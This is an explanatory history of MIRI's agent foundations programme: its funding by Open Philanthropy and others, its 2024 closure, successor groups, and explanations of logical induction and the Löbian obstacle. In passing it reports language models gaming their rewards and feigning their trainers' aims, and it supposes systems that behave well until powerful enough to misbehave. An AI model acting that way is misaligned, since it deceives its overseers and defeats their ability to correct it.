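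Dewey raised the best objection to this argument himself. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. He blamed social factors and poor communication for that, so he needed a reason not to explain AI researchers' lack of interest the same way. He answered that a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated the decision theory thought well of it, and he had no comparable evidence for highly reliable agent design.

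Because of these two doubts, he put the chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20%, assuming that researchers did little other alignment work. He lowered this to 10% because he expected them to do other work, and he was about 75% confident that some of it was more promising.

Dewey's alternative owed a lot to Christiano. He wanted researchers to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to check with people when a situation is unfamiliar or the stakes are high. A disastrous decision could then come only from a series of steps that people had endorsed. Christiano had argued that a system didn't need a perfect model of human wishes, because even a rough one would be enough for it to ask questions and avoid killing or manipulating its users. Dewey thought this approach would be easier to apply to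 real systems than MIRI's theory, and less dependent on researchers noticing every important problem in advance. If the theory turned out to be necessary, he hoped that failures in earlier systems would show this in time. He admitted that some failures would not appear early, including those of a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to get away with behaving badly.

One reader worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because it was newer and fewer people had criticised it. Dewey conceded that his own arguments for the approach were loose and that researchers had done little work on it. He also thought there was more than a 1% chance that MIRI was closer to the truth, because its researchers were thoughtful and had a good record on the risks of AI.

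A 10% chance of helping to prevent a catastrophe could justify a lot of money, so Dewey considered what a grant would add. Other funders were likely to neglect highly reliable agent design, and MIRI could expand if it had more money. But he expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who knew both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. Highly reliable agent design seemed much less useful for that because so few AI researchers liked it. He wanted enough of it to continue that other researchers would encounter it and people could find out whether it was more important than it looked. MIRI's size seemed about right for this, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to do more.

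### MIRI's reply and the portfolio argument

Soares replied that Dewey's argument was a decent summary, but he changed the third step. He worried that design decisions that look small early on could later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared them to a choice the designers of the C programming language made in the early 1970s, which was to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. A program that misses the marker can run on into other parts of memory, and this was still a major source of security holes decades later.

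He did not expect that AI code would have to be free of bugs. He thought a serious flaw would most likely mean that the system didn't work. A careful team might also find that its system was obviously misaligned and be unable to fix it in a reasonable time. This position is more moderate than the one Dewey had summarised, in which minor mistakes lead directly to catastrophe.

Dewey had presented the theory mainly as protection against problems that nobody had thought of. Soares said that MIRI often had foreseeable problems in mind, but didn't expect each piece of theory to solve one of them. For example, MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any realistic reasoner has to cope with it, not to prevent one particular failure. This confused Dewey because it sounded as if MIRI was not using particular failures to choose its research. MIRI then listed several failures, such as a goal that matches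 the intended one in a weak system but differs from it in a stronger one. It expected a better general understanding of reasoning to help with many of these at once.

Soares agreed that AIXI had little influence, and thought this was because it combined ideas the field already used. He offered better precedents, including Shannon's work and the use of Bayesian probability to justify machine learning methods. These show that theory can help AI researchers, but they don't fully answer Dewey, who had asked for an example of someone using a complete description of an AI system to make that system safer.

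Another argument for funding MIRI applied even to people who didn't think its approach was likely to work. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, argued in August 2017 that the field needed a portfolio of research covering the range of reasonable assumptions. MIRI's research was controversial, but it rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

The strength of this argument depends on the size of the rest of the field. One simple assumption is that, if a research programme can work at all, each doubling of the number of people in it adds the same amount of value. The expected value of one more researcher is then proportional to p/n, where p is the chance that the programme can work and n is the number of people already in it. For illustration, p is Dewey's 10% for agent foundations and an arbitrary 50% for everything else.

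| | Agent foundations | All other alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| About 2017 (10 and 40 people) | 0.10 / 10 = 0.010 | 0.50 / 40 = 0.0125 |
| 2025 (8 and 600 people) | 0.10 / 8 = 0.0125 | 0.50 / 600 = 0.0008 |

In 2017 the two values are nearly equal, which fits Dewey's judgement that MIRI was about the right size. By 2025 an extra researcher is worth 15 times as much in agent foundations as elsewhere, unless the chance that agent foundations works has fallen far below 10%. Treating everything else as one programme favours agent foundations, but even if the other 600 people were in ten separate programmes, each with a 10% chance, an extra researcher would still be worth more than seven times as much in agent foundations. Someone who agreed with Dewey in 2017 had a reason to reconsider as the rest of the field grew.

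### The grants of 2017

Despite Dewey's ambivalence, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years in October 2017. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was close to what Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016, but the total was larger because the grant ran for longer. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017), the aim was now to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

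The change was largely due to a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom others in the field considered outstanding. Most of the advisers' arguments still left the staff sceptical, but the staff now saw a much more robust case that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. They had also made more grants in the area, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

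MIRI's share of Open Philanthropy's AI spending in 2017 depends heavily on which other grants one counts. Ngo lists $3.75 million for MIRI, almost $10 million for university groups and $30 million for OpenAI. Karnofsky (2018), in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, puts total AI spending at about $40 million. He also reports that three technical safety grants, to MIRI and to research groups at Berkeley and Stanford, totaled $6.5 million.

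| MIRI's $3.75 million as a share of | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo's figures, including OpenAI | $43.75 million | 8.6% |
| Ngo's figures, excluding OpenAI | $13.75 million | 27% |
| The three technical safety grants | $6.5 million | 58% |

The two sets of figures are compatible only if Karnofsky's "about $40 million" was closer to $44 million and nearly all of the remainder went to universities. That is possible, but the 27% is less certain than it looks. All these figures also count multi-year grants entirely in the year they were awarded. This doesn't affect the comparison between MIRI and OpenAI, since both grants ran for three years and OpenAI got eight times as much per year.

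Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the OpenAI grant depended on a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety work. Most of OpenAI's research at the time was meant to advance AI in general, but Open Philanthropy's staff thought that if transformative AI came within about 20 years, OpenAI might have far more influence over the result than any organisation that worked only on safety. The grant therefore did not reflect a preference for one kind of alignment research over another, and leaving it out gives a better picture of how Open Philanthropy divided its research money. Without it, MIRI got at least a quarter of that money, which was more than its share of the people in the field by then.

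The university grants probably did more to change the make-up of the field. Dewey (2017) explained in a talk that Open Philanthropy wanted a large and lively academic field before transformative AI arrived. A funder can measure whether a field is growing, even though it can't test which grants improve the long-term future. Open Philanthropy's technical priorities were getting AI systems to learn what people want and making them reliable in situations unlike their training, and machine-learning departments already had people with the right skills. It funded professors, who supported students, and it planned fellowships for doctoral students and workshops at the main conferences.

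Agent foundations had no university departments to train new researchers. A grant to MIRI supported a few researchers at one institute, while a grant to a machine-learning professor could pay for the training of several new ones. Even if a funder had divided money equally between the two fields, machine-learning safety would probably have grown faster.

### Whether money or people limited the work

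Open Philanthropy kept funding MIRI after 2017. In 2019 it awarded MIRI $2,652,500 over two years, in addition to the 2017 grant (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*). In 2020 it awarded $7,703,750 over two years, MIRI's largest grant up to then and almost eight times as much per year as Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI.

| Award | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
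| August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years |

A committee set the size of the last two grants by combining its members' judgements, and Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) records that Open Philanthropy still saw the pros and cons much as before. The later increases therefore don't show that it had come to believe in the research. Not all the money supported agent foundations in the narrow sense, because the grants were for general support and MIRI was then putting much of its effort into the directions it had begun in 2017.

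Part of the 2020 grant was supposed to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership after prosecutors charged him. Moskovitz and Tuna paid the whole amount instead, according to a later update to *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (Karnofsky, 2019).

MIRI had other donors too. In *2017 in review* (2018), it thanked supporters who had been generous during the 2017 cryptocurrency boom and said it was in an "excellent position" to go ahead with its plans. In 2020 it received $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, according to its *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020). The largest gifts came in 2021, when an anonymous donor gave about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave about $4.4 million. Together, these two gifts were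 larger than Open Philanthropy's four grants combined.

Soares said in 2016 that he would stop spending time on fundraising if MIRI had a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves. That budget would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy to provide $4.38 million a year in 2020 and 2021, or about 60% of its budget, which implies a budget of about $7.3 million a year. Open Philanthropy alone was by then giving MIRI more than Soares had said it needed. MIRI did not run another public fundraiser until 2025, after it had given up technical research.

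Funding probably limited MIRI in 2016 and 2017, as Dewey thought, but not for several years afterwards. MIRI lacked both people who could do the work and a research direction that its leaders believed in. More money in 2020 would not have saved the programme that Soares gave up that year.

Money may have mattered more outside MIRI. MIRI's reserves did not help a student who wanted to work on embedded agency at a university, or a researcher who did not want to work in secret. They needed a supervisor or their own grant, and Open Philanthropy's academic programme mostly funded machine learning. It is unknown how many of them gave up for this reason.

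Keeping agent foundations at its early share of the field would also have cost far more than MIRI's budget. In 2016 MIRI spent about $2 million and had seven research fellows, which comes to almost $290,000 per fellow, including the institute's running costs. At that rate, the 200 researchers needed to make up a third of the field in 2025 would have cost about $57 million a year, more than Open Philanthropy awarded for all its AI work in 2017. No funder came close to trying this, and it is doubtful that anyone could have found 200 suitable people.

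### Funding for theory in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI did not last. The 2020 grant covered two years, and the funder's critics later complained that MIRI could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy.

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research in 21 areas. Most of the areas involved experiments on language models or interpretability. A few were theoretical, including why training favours some solutions over others, but agent foundations was not on the list. One critic argues that Open Philanthropy prefers work that academics can do without fully understanding the problem and that funders can easily assess, in the hope that AI systems will later help with the rest. The critic argues that nobody can safely hand the problem to AI systems without a theory of what they should solve,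 and thinks Open Philanthropy funds too little theory, although many promising people would prefer to work on it.

The UK AI Security Institute has been more open to mathematics. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, initially a £15 million fund, whose research questions cover computational complexity, game theory and learning theory as well as experimental subjects. Work on the learning-theoretic agenda could fit these questions fairly easily, though philosophical work on what an agent is would be harder to fit.

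Smaller funders suit individual researchers better. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to individuals, which matters because few organizations hire people to work on agent foundations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, agreed to match the first $1.6 million of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser. But by then MIRI was raising money mainly to warn the public and governments about superintelligent AI, so the match is weak evidence of the fund's support for theory.

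### The charge that grants followed prestige

Ngo accuses Open Philanthropy of giving money according to conventional prestige. Karnofsky first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007, and later wrote that its lack of impressive endorsements from relevant experts had mattered more to him than anything else about it. He changed his mind after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* impressed well-known people. Ngo thinks Karnofsky should have concluded that MIRI had seen something the experts had missed, and given it more money than it could use. Instead, Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI was half the size of its grant to the Future of Life Institute the year before, and about a tenth the size of its grant to Russell's centre at Berkeley. Ngo thinks Dewey repeated the mistake when he counted weak support among AI researchers against MIRI, since most of those researchers didn't yet take AGI seriously.

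The history of the grants partly supports him. One favourable review from an eminent researcher did more to raise MIRI's funding in 2017 than Dewey's long study of the agenda. But the reviewer had examined a particular result, and Open Philanthropy had failed to find anyone with similar qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's work. Because the reviewer's identity isn't public, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether Open Philanthropy relied on the reviewer's expertise or fame.

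Ngo's account of Dewey is less fair. Dewey's first reasons for doubt were that the theory might not apply to real systems and that a better approach existed. Among researchers, he relied most on the technical advisers, who took AGI very seriously. A stronger complaint is that these advisers were not neutral. Christiano's ideas were the main alternative to MIRI's, and he and Amodei both worked at OpenAI by 2017. Open Philanthropy disclosed in its write-up of the OpenAI grant that both men lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. One small group of friends and colleagues had a great deal of influence over which approach was funded. This doesn't show that their technical judgement was wrong, and Christiano was the adviser most favourable to MIRI in 2016.

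Wei Dai answered Ngo differently. He pointed out that MIRI had planned for years to build a self-improving AI with a small team, which he considered a serious strategic mistake, and argued that a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for an attempt. Ngo questioned whether MIRI still had the plan by then. He added that the plan's first step was to solve agent foundations, so if the theory failed, the plan would fail without doing much harm. Both of Ngo's points are reasonable, but Dai's example weakens the argument that MIRI's early warnings show its research was good, because people can be the first to notice a danger and still be wrong about how to prevent it.

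*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, another reply to Ngo, argues that experts were slow to agree with MIRI because new theories rarely replace old ones until an experiment favours them, and MIRI made its arguments years before anyone could test them. The best evidence arrived only after 2024, when language models exploited flaws in their rewards and sometimes pretended to share their trainers' aims. This delay helps explain why well-known researchers ignored MIRI's warnings. It explains less about how they received agent foundations, because the experiments confirmed MIRI's fears about AI systems but not its mathematics.

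In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky makes the broader charge that Open Philanthropy underestimated both how soon advanced AI would come and how likely it was to end in ruin, and that these beliefs controlled funding. A higher estimate of the danger would probably have helped MIRI, but shorter timelines might have hurt it. Dewey said in 2017 that there was a greater than 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and that Open Philanthropy judged its work largely by whether it would be useful in that case. Its advisers thought agent foundations was least likely to help if transformative AI came that soon.

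## MIRI's withdrawal and where the research continues

After giving up on its 2017 research directions, MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan and didn't find one. It kept a small agent foundations team. In late 2021 it also began publishing long conversations in which Yudkowsky and Soares argued with other alignment researchers, including Ngo and Christiano.

Yudkowsky and Ngo argued about how much useful work an AI system could do before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky thought that a system able to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI would have to plan well enough to be dangerous itself, unless someone had already aligned it. Ngo was more hopeful that weaker systems could do a lot of valuable research first.

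Yudkowsky wrote at the time that he saw no way to succeed through hard work alone, and that people could only hope he was wrong about something important. MIRI's leaders thought the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed, and that most other researchers were working on side issues or assuming away the hard parts. They still considered it a mistake to give up.

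### The change of mission

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, who had recently become MIRI's chief executive, announced that MIRI would probably prioritize policy and communications over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it much better. In its first newsletter since July 2022, MIRI (2024) explained that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement.

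Both changes had come quickly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of MIRI's staff had expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when AGI would arrive, and the median estimate was nine years away. The public and policymakers also took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and at a US Senate forum Bourgon attended, the majority leader asked those present for their probability of doom.

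If Soares was right that deconfusion is largely serial, a short deadline is especially bad for agent foundations, because hiring more people can't make up for the lack of time.

Lack of money doesn't explain the change. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, and still expected to have $10 million in reserve at the end of 2025.

In the January announcement, Bourgon wrote that MIRI would continue its alignment research and expand its research team. The announcement didn't say that MIRI would close its agent foundations team. One staff member disagreed with the new priorities in a note to the announcement. This person thought research was what MIRI did best, and suggested using MIRI's experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks that could support regulation.

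### The end of the agent foundations team

Five months later, MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced they grew increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in the time available.

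MIRI's leaders had considered keeping the team and changing what it worked on. They had also considered fiscal sponsorship, in which the team would run independently and raise its own funds while MIRI handled its money and legal status. MIRI already had a similar arrangement with AI Impacts. The leaders decided that parting ways made the most sense, but didn't explain why.

In August, Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI Seeking Funding* that discussions about the team's future had taken much of his research time in the first half of the year, and that grant and job applications had then taken more. He had been out of work for a little over a month and had no funding, so he asked readers for monthly donations. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to continue roughly the same research, and he planned to.

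### Too late or mistaken

MIRI said it closed the team because agent foundations, though a sensible programme, wouldn't finish in time. It didn't say that the research was misguided and wouldn't help even with plenty of time. It also called some of the team's work "stellar", although people tend to be generous in farewells. The advice Demski got from colleagues at MIRI is better evidence that they didn't consider the research mistaken.

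But lack of time can't be the whole explanation. MIRI was now campaigning for a long halt to AI development, and a halt is valuable partly because it gives researchers time to solve problems they otherwise wouldn't solve soon enough. One reader of the newsletter therefore asked why MIRI wouldn't at least sponsor work it thought people would eventually need.

A MIRI employee replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. Its leaders didn't have enough hope for agent foundations "in particular" to keep supporting it, though the employee thought it was good that the research existed. MIRI was open to alignment projects that would be valuable only if a halt happened, and to ones that would be valuable without it. So its leaders thought agent foundations was less promising than other things MIRI could do, even allowing for the possibility of more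 time.

Soares and Yudkowsky had another reason for pessimism. According to the January announcement, both thought that humanity, at its current level of intelligence, shouldn't try to align superintelligent AI. They wanted people to find ways to enhance human intelligence first and then leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. This is a doubt about the researchers' ability more than about the subject. It doesn't fully answer the reader's question either, because, as the reader pointed out, those smarter people would presumably want as much earlier work as possible.

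### The search for a new home

Some people who cared about agent foundations came to think the split might help. One supporter had drafted an open letter against it, arguing that theorists needed to be ready if AI systems became good enough to speed up their research. After talking to the team, the supporter decided the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work, where they could raise their own money and set their own agenda. The supporter was trying to arrange fiscal sponsorship for them, but the researchers hadn't agreed on a leader or a common programme. The most likely result seemed to be an umbrella organisation for people working separately.

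The nearest thing to such an umbrella was the Agent Foundations Field Network, or AFFINE. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists no grant to it. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $165,000 for AFFINE's technical research and $79,000 for a project on algorithm design, together 0.7% of a $34.33 million round. AFFINE got another $203,000 in 2026. At MIRI's 2016 cost of almost $290,000 per research fellow, the three grants would have paid for about one and a half researchers for a year.

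Individual researchers and small groups did better, as the grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund show.

| Recipient | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $103,000 | $593,000 | $500,000 |
| AFFINE | – | $244,000 | $203,000 |
| Dovetail | – | – | $1,019,000 |
| James Payor | – | $202,000 | $207,000 |
| John Wentworth and David Lorell | – | $488,000 | – |
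| CORAL | – | $140,000 | – |
| Total | $103,000 | $1,667,000 | $1,929,000 |

The 2025 total is almost 5% of that year's round, well above the share of alignment researchers who worked on agent foundations. Soares and Bourgon were two of the twelve people who evaluated applications that year, and their six-member panel recommended about $630,000 of this money. The panel's recommendations combine its members' views, so we can't tell from them what either man thought of the research. The institute's withdrawal clearly didn't turn this funder against the research.

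MIRI also kept a practical connection with at least one researcher, Sam Eisenstat, who had worked on agent foundations there. The fund paid his 2026 grant entirely through MIRI, much as MIRI might have sponsored the whole team.

Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, joined Tallinn in funding the 2026 round, giving about $1.8 million. In 2024 a reader predicted that researchers separated from MIRI would find it easier to get money from people who disagreed with MIRI's politics. The grants are consistent with this prediction, although part of Moskovitz's money reached Eisenstat through MIRI.

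This funding is fragile because it depends on two donors and a few evaluators with little time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who evaluated applications in 2024 and 2025, includes a section on "Math, Decision Theory and Agent Foundations" in his guide for donors, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025). He warns that he couldn't seriously investigate all the promising applications, even though he worked well beyond the required hours. The only 2024 grant in the table came entirely from the three-person panel he sat on.

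### The groups and their questions

Agent foundations no longer has a central institute. In 2025 and 2026, its main programmes each had one to about five people, plus a few part-time helpers.

**Tiling agents.** Demski asks when an agent that can rewrite itself, or build a successor, will preserve the properties that make it safe. An agent could change almost everything else about itself and still count as tiling if it kept those properties. As in robust delegation, the hard part is for the agent to trust something smarter than itself. Demski is looking for general grounds for that trust, such as an understanding of the successor's goals.

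**The learning-theoretic agenda.** Kosoy's group, CORAL, had the equivalent of two full-time staff in 2025. It is trying to prove that certain kinds of agent learn to act well even in a world too complicated for them to describe. Its main tool is infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, an agent watching a stream of digits might suspect that every second digit is 0 and have no idea about the others. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to assign probabilities to all the digits, but an infra-Bayesian one can be the set of all probability distributions that fit the pattern. The agent then chooses the policy that does best in the worst case within that set.

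Suppose the agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 40% and 70%. A bet that pays $10 if it rains is then worth between $4 and $7 on average. The agent judges the bet by the lower figure, so it prefers a certain $5. This caution gives the agent guarantees without a complete model of the world, but it can make the agent turn down good opportunities.

ALTER (2024), an Israeli non-profit that had supported this research, reported that one researcher was using the theory to interpret quantum physics and that MATS scholars had worked on how infra-Bayesian agents might bargain. At the time, ALTER was separating this work from its other activities.

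**Natural abstractions.** Wentworth and Lorell study whether very different minds would end up with the same concepts. Suppose someone flips a bent coin a thousand times. An observer can estimate how bent the coin is from almost any few hundred flips. Once the observer knows the bend, seeing some of the flips doesn't help predict the rest. Wentworth and Lorell look for concepts that have both of these properties, as the coin's bend does, because any mind that predicts the world well has reason to find them useful.

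This is relevant to the 2014 example of a system that learns from labelled scenes and builds smiling dolls. If a machine's concept of a person is the same as ours, its designers may be able to refer to people directly when they specify its goal, but otherwise more labelled examples may not help much.

**Dovetail**, Altair's group, which McAleese put at five people, asks whether anything that reliably behaves like an agent must have the parts of an agent inside it, such as a model of the world and a way to compare plans. A lookup table with a response to every possible situation would behave like an agent without planning, but it would be far too large to build. The interesting question is therefore how much planning machinery a system of realistic size must have. Dovetail's 2026 grant, about $200,000 for each of the five, was by far the largest in the table.

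**Independent researchers.** Eisenstat has developed a theory of how a mind should organise what it knows into concepts, which has much in common with Wentworth and Lorell's work. Payor studies the foundations of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what it should.

Theorists at universities and companies work on related problems, usually starting from existing AI systems. At Google DeepMind, Tom Everitt and others use causal diagrams to study what agents have an incentive to do. Timaeus studies how structure forms in a neural network during training, and Simplex studies how networks represent the world they are trained to predict. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $829,000 for Timaeus, partly as matching funds, and $647,000 for Simplex. Together, these amounts are about three-quarters of the total for everyone in the table.

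Dellago posted notices about two more groups that were starting up. AIXI Labs, which is close to the older agent foundations tradition, plans to use Hutter's theory both to strengthen the technical case that superintelligent AI is dangerous and to develop safeguards. Principia, led by Andrew Saxe in London, is clearly outside agent foundations. It studies how modern machine-learning systems represent what they learn and apply it to new cases, and it was hiring two or three research fellows for six months.

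### Conferences and training

Researchers from these groups meet at an annual conference at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* describes a five-day meeting in March 2026 for about 35 people, the third in the series. Although the event is small, its planned attendance exceeds even generous counts of full-time agent foundations researchers in 2025, so the organisers must have expected many part-time researchers and people from nearby fields.

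AFFINE tried a longer format with its first seminar, held near Prague from 28 April to 28 May 2026. AFFINE covered food and accommodation for the thirty participants, most of whom had a background in science or mathematics. The mentors included Demski, Kosoy and Ngo.

*AFFINE a Retrospective* (2026) describes a month-long programme that its organisers designed in response to what they disliked about other training programmes, most of which last a few months and reward results that outsiders can recognise. A newcomer can produce such results quickly only by accepting someone else's statement of the problem, and the organisers thought nobody had yet stated the alignment problem properly. They asked participants to spend the month understanding the whole problem and told them not to attempt anything they could finish in that time.

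This proved hard. Participants assumed that the organisers would secretly judge them on output, and one recalled that halfway through the organisers told everyone to stop trying to produce output. The organisers eventually found that stating the aim plainly worked best. There were too few good mentors, so participants mostly taught one another, using an app where they could list the topics they could explain.

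Participants gave the seminar 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, and 8.6 for its effect on how they understood alignment. These scores are good, but they come from people who had chosen to spend a month there, and they don't measure whether anyone will produce good theory. Some participants planned careers in governance or public communication rather than research. The organisers at first considered this a flaw, then decided to invite such people deliberately.

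The organisers also thought their kind of training was becoming more valuable because AI systems had become so good at technical mathematics. If machines can solve well-stated problems, people will mainly be needed to work out which problems to state. Demski told them that a recent Claude model had passed "some sort of tipping point" for him, because he could now keep making progress with its help.

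AFFINE planned another seminar for January 2027 and hoped to start a longer fellowship and eventually a permanent hub. But its budget was tiny. After the first seminar, it asked donors for money, partly to pay its three core organisers the minimum wage for two months.

### What remains of the 2014 agenda

Most of MIRI's original problems still have someone working on them, often with different methods.

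| Topic in the 2014 agenda | Closest work in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning about smarter agents | Tiling agents |
| Realistic world-models | Infra-Bayesianism; AIXI Labs |
| Decision theory | A topic at the 2025 and 2026 conferences |
| Logical uncertainty | Logical induction, a topic at the 2026 conference |
| Learning what to value | Natural abstractions, in part |

*Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* lists older topics, such as embedded agency and several rival decision theories, alongside newer ones, such as natural abstractions, infra-Bayesian learning theory and whether training can produce a system with aims of its own. The topics Iliad chose for 2026 also include causality and bounded optimality, the study of how well an agent can do with limited computing power.

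The largest change is in the purpose of the theory. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to describe an ideal reasoner that engineers could approximate. Dovetail, Wentworth and Lorell mostly ask what agents and their concepts will be like when nobody has designed them, a more natural question now that developers train AI systems instead of writing them by hand. Demski's work is closer to the original aim, since he wants to know which agents could safely build their own successors.

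Researchers also share more of their work. Demski left MIRI feeling "somewhat burned-out" about secrecy. He had never been clear what would happen if the team found something important, and he thought a lack of outside feedback had slowed the research significantly, though Soares had expected privacy to speed it up. He began opening some of his research calls to the public. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $170,000 for a new publication, *The Alignment Journal*, which might eventually accept papers on deconfusion.

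## Whether a theory of ideal agents applies to neural networks

Agent foundations researchers prove theorems about idealised agents, but developers train neural networks without designing how the networks reason. A theorem about idealised agents can be true and important without being useful for understanding a network. Logical induction and the Löbian obstacle, two of the field's best-known results, show how wide the gap between the theory and real networks can be.

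### Logical induction

Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs, so the reasoner must be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard that a reasoner with limited time can meet.

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means that the reasoner is 75% confident that day. Over time, a slow but reliable process proves more and more theorems. Traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices. They can use any strategy that a computer can work out on day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

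A trader exploits the market if, over all days, its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. The possible gains and losses on a given day are what the trader's holdings would be worth under each assignment of true and false to the statements that is consistent with the theorems proved by then. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit the market.

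Suppose the reasoner always sells shares in "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents, and the proof arrives on day 100. A trader who buys one share a day never risks more than about $50. After the proof, every new share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. The reasoner can stop this only by raising its price.

Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose there is a proof that at least one of two statements is true, but no proof of either one. A trader who buys ten shares in the first at 20 cents each and ten in the second at 30 cents each pays $5 for shares that must be worth at least $10. A reasoner who kept offering these prices would fail the criterion.

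If no efficient method can predict the nth digit of π for very large n, about one in ten of these digits will be a 7, and no trader can tell which. If the reasoner kept pricing statements that such a digit is a 7 at 15 cents, a trader could sell them and make about 5 cents each on average. If it kept the price at 5 cents, a trader could make the same profit by buying. The reasoner therefore learns to set the price at about 10 cents.

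Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet the criterion. Their algorithm gives every efficient trader a limited budget and combines them all into one firm, which copies each trader's deals at a small fixed scale. If any single trader could gain without limit, so could the firm, because the other traders' combined losses have a limit. The algorithm therefore only has to limit the firm's gains. Each day it searches for prices that keep the firm's gain small, whatever turns out to be true. The limit is 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on, which keeps the total below $1.

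Such prices exist because traders must respond smoothly to price changes. If a trader buys at 40 cents and sells at 60, there is a price in between at which it does neither. The same rule handles paradoxical statements, such as "The price of this statement is below 50 cents." At 40 cents the statement is true, so its shares are too cheap, and at 60 cents it is false, so they are too expensive. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, no price would be stable. Since they have to switch gradually, the reasoner settles on a price very close to 50 cents.

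Many good properties follow from the criterion. The reasoner's prices eventually settle and obey the laws of probability. It also learns to recognise theorems before anyone can prove them. For example, suppose a list of theorems is easy to write down, but the first takes a day to prove, the second 10 days, the third 100, and so on. After some point on the list, the reasoner is nearly certain of each theorem as soon as it comes up.

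Garrabrant and colleagues called their own algorithm impractical. It searches for prices by brute force and has no way to choose which questions are worth computing time. Its guarantees also hold only eventually, and no program can calculate how long that will take. Such a program could be used to decide which statements are provable, which is known to be impossible. It would give every provable statement a deadline for reaching 90 cents, 99 cents and so on. Someone could then search for a proof and for a missed deadline at the same time, and one search would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement stays some distance below $1.

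*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extended the approach from beliefs to choices. Its agent keeps testing efficiently computable hypotheses about which options give high rewards, and follows those whose predictions prove accurate. This theory also describes long-run behavior.

A language model that guesses the answer to a hard sum is also estimating something it hasn't had time to compute, so logical induction applies to something networks do. But the theory doesn't show that any network makes these estimates well. An engineer can't test a network against the logical induction criterion either, because changing a reasoner's probabilities on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it meets the criterion. A network could give absurd answers for many years and still meet it by reasoning well from then on.

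### The Löbian obstacle

The Löbian obstacle arises when an agent that relies on proof wants to build a smarter successor or rewrite itself. Suppose both agents use the same proof system, S. The first agent can't check the successor's actions one by one, because it is building the successor to think of things that it can't think of itself. It needs a general argument:

1. The successor acts only when it has proved in S that the action is safe.
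2. Whatever S proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does is safe.

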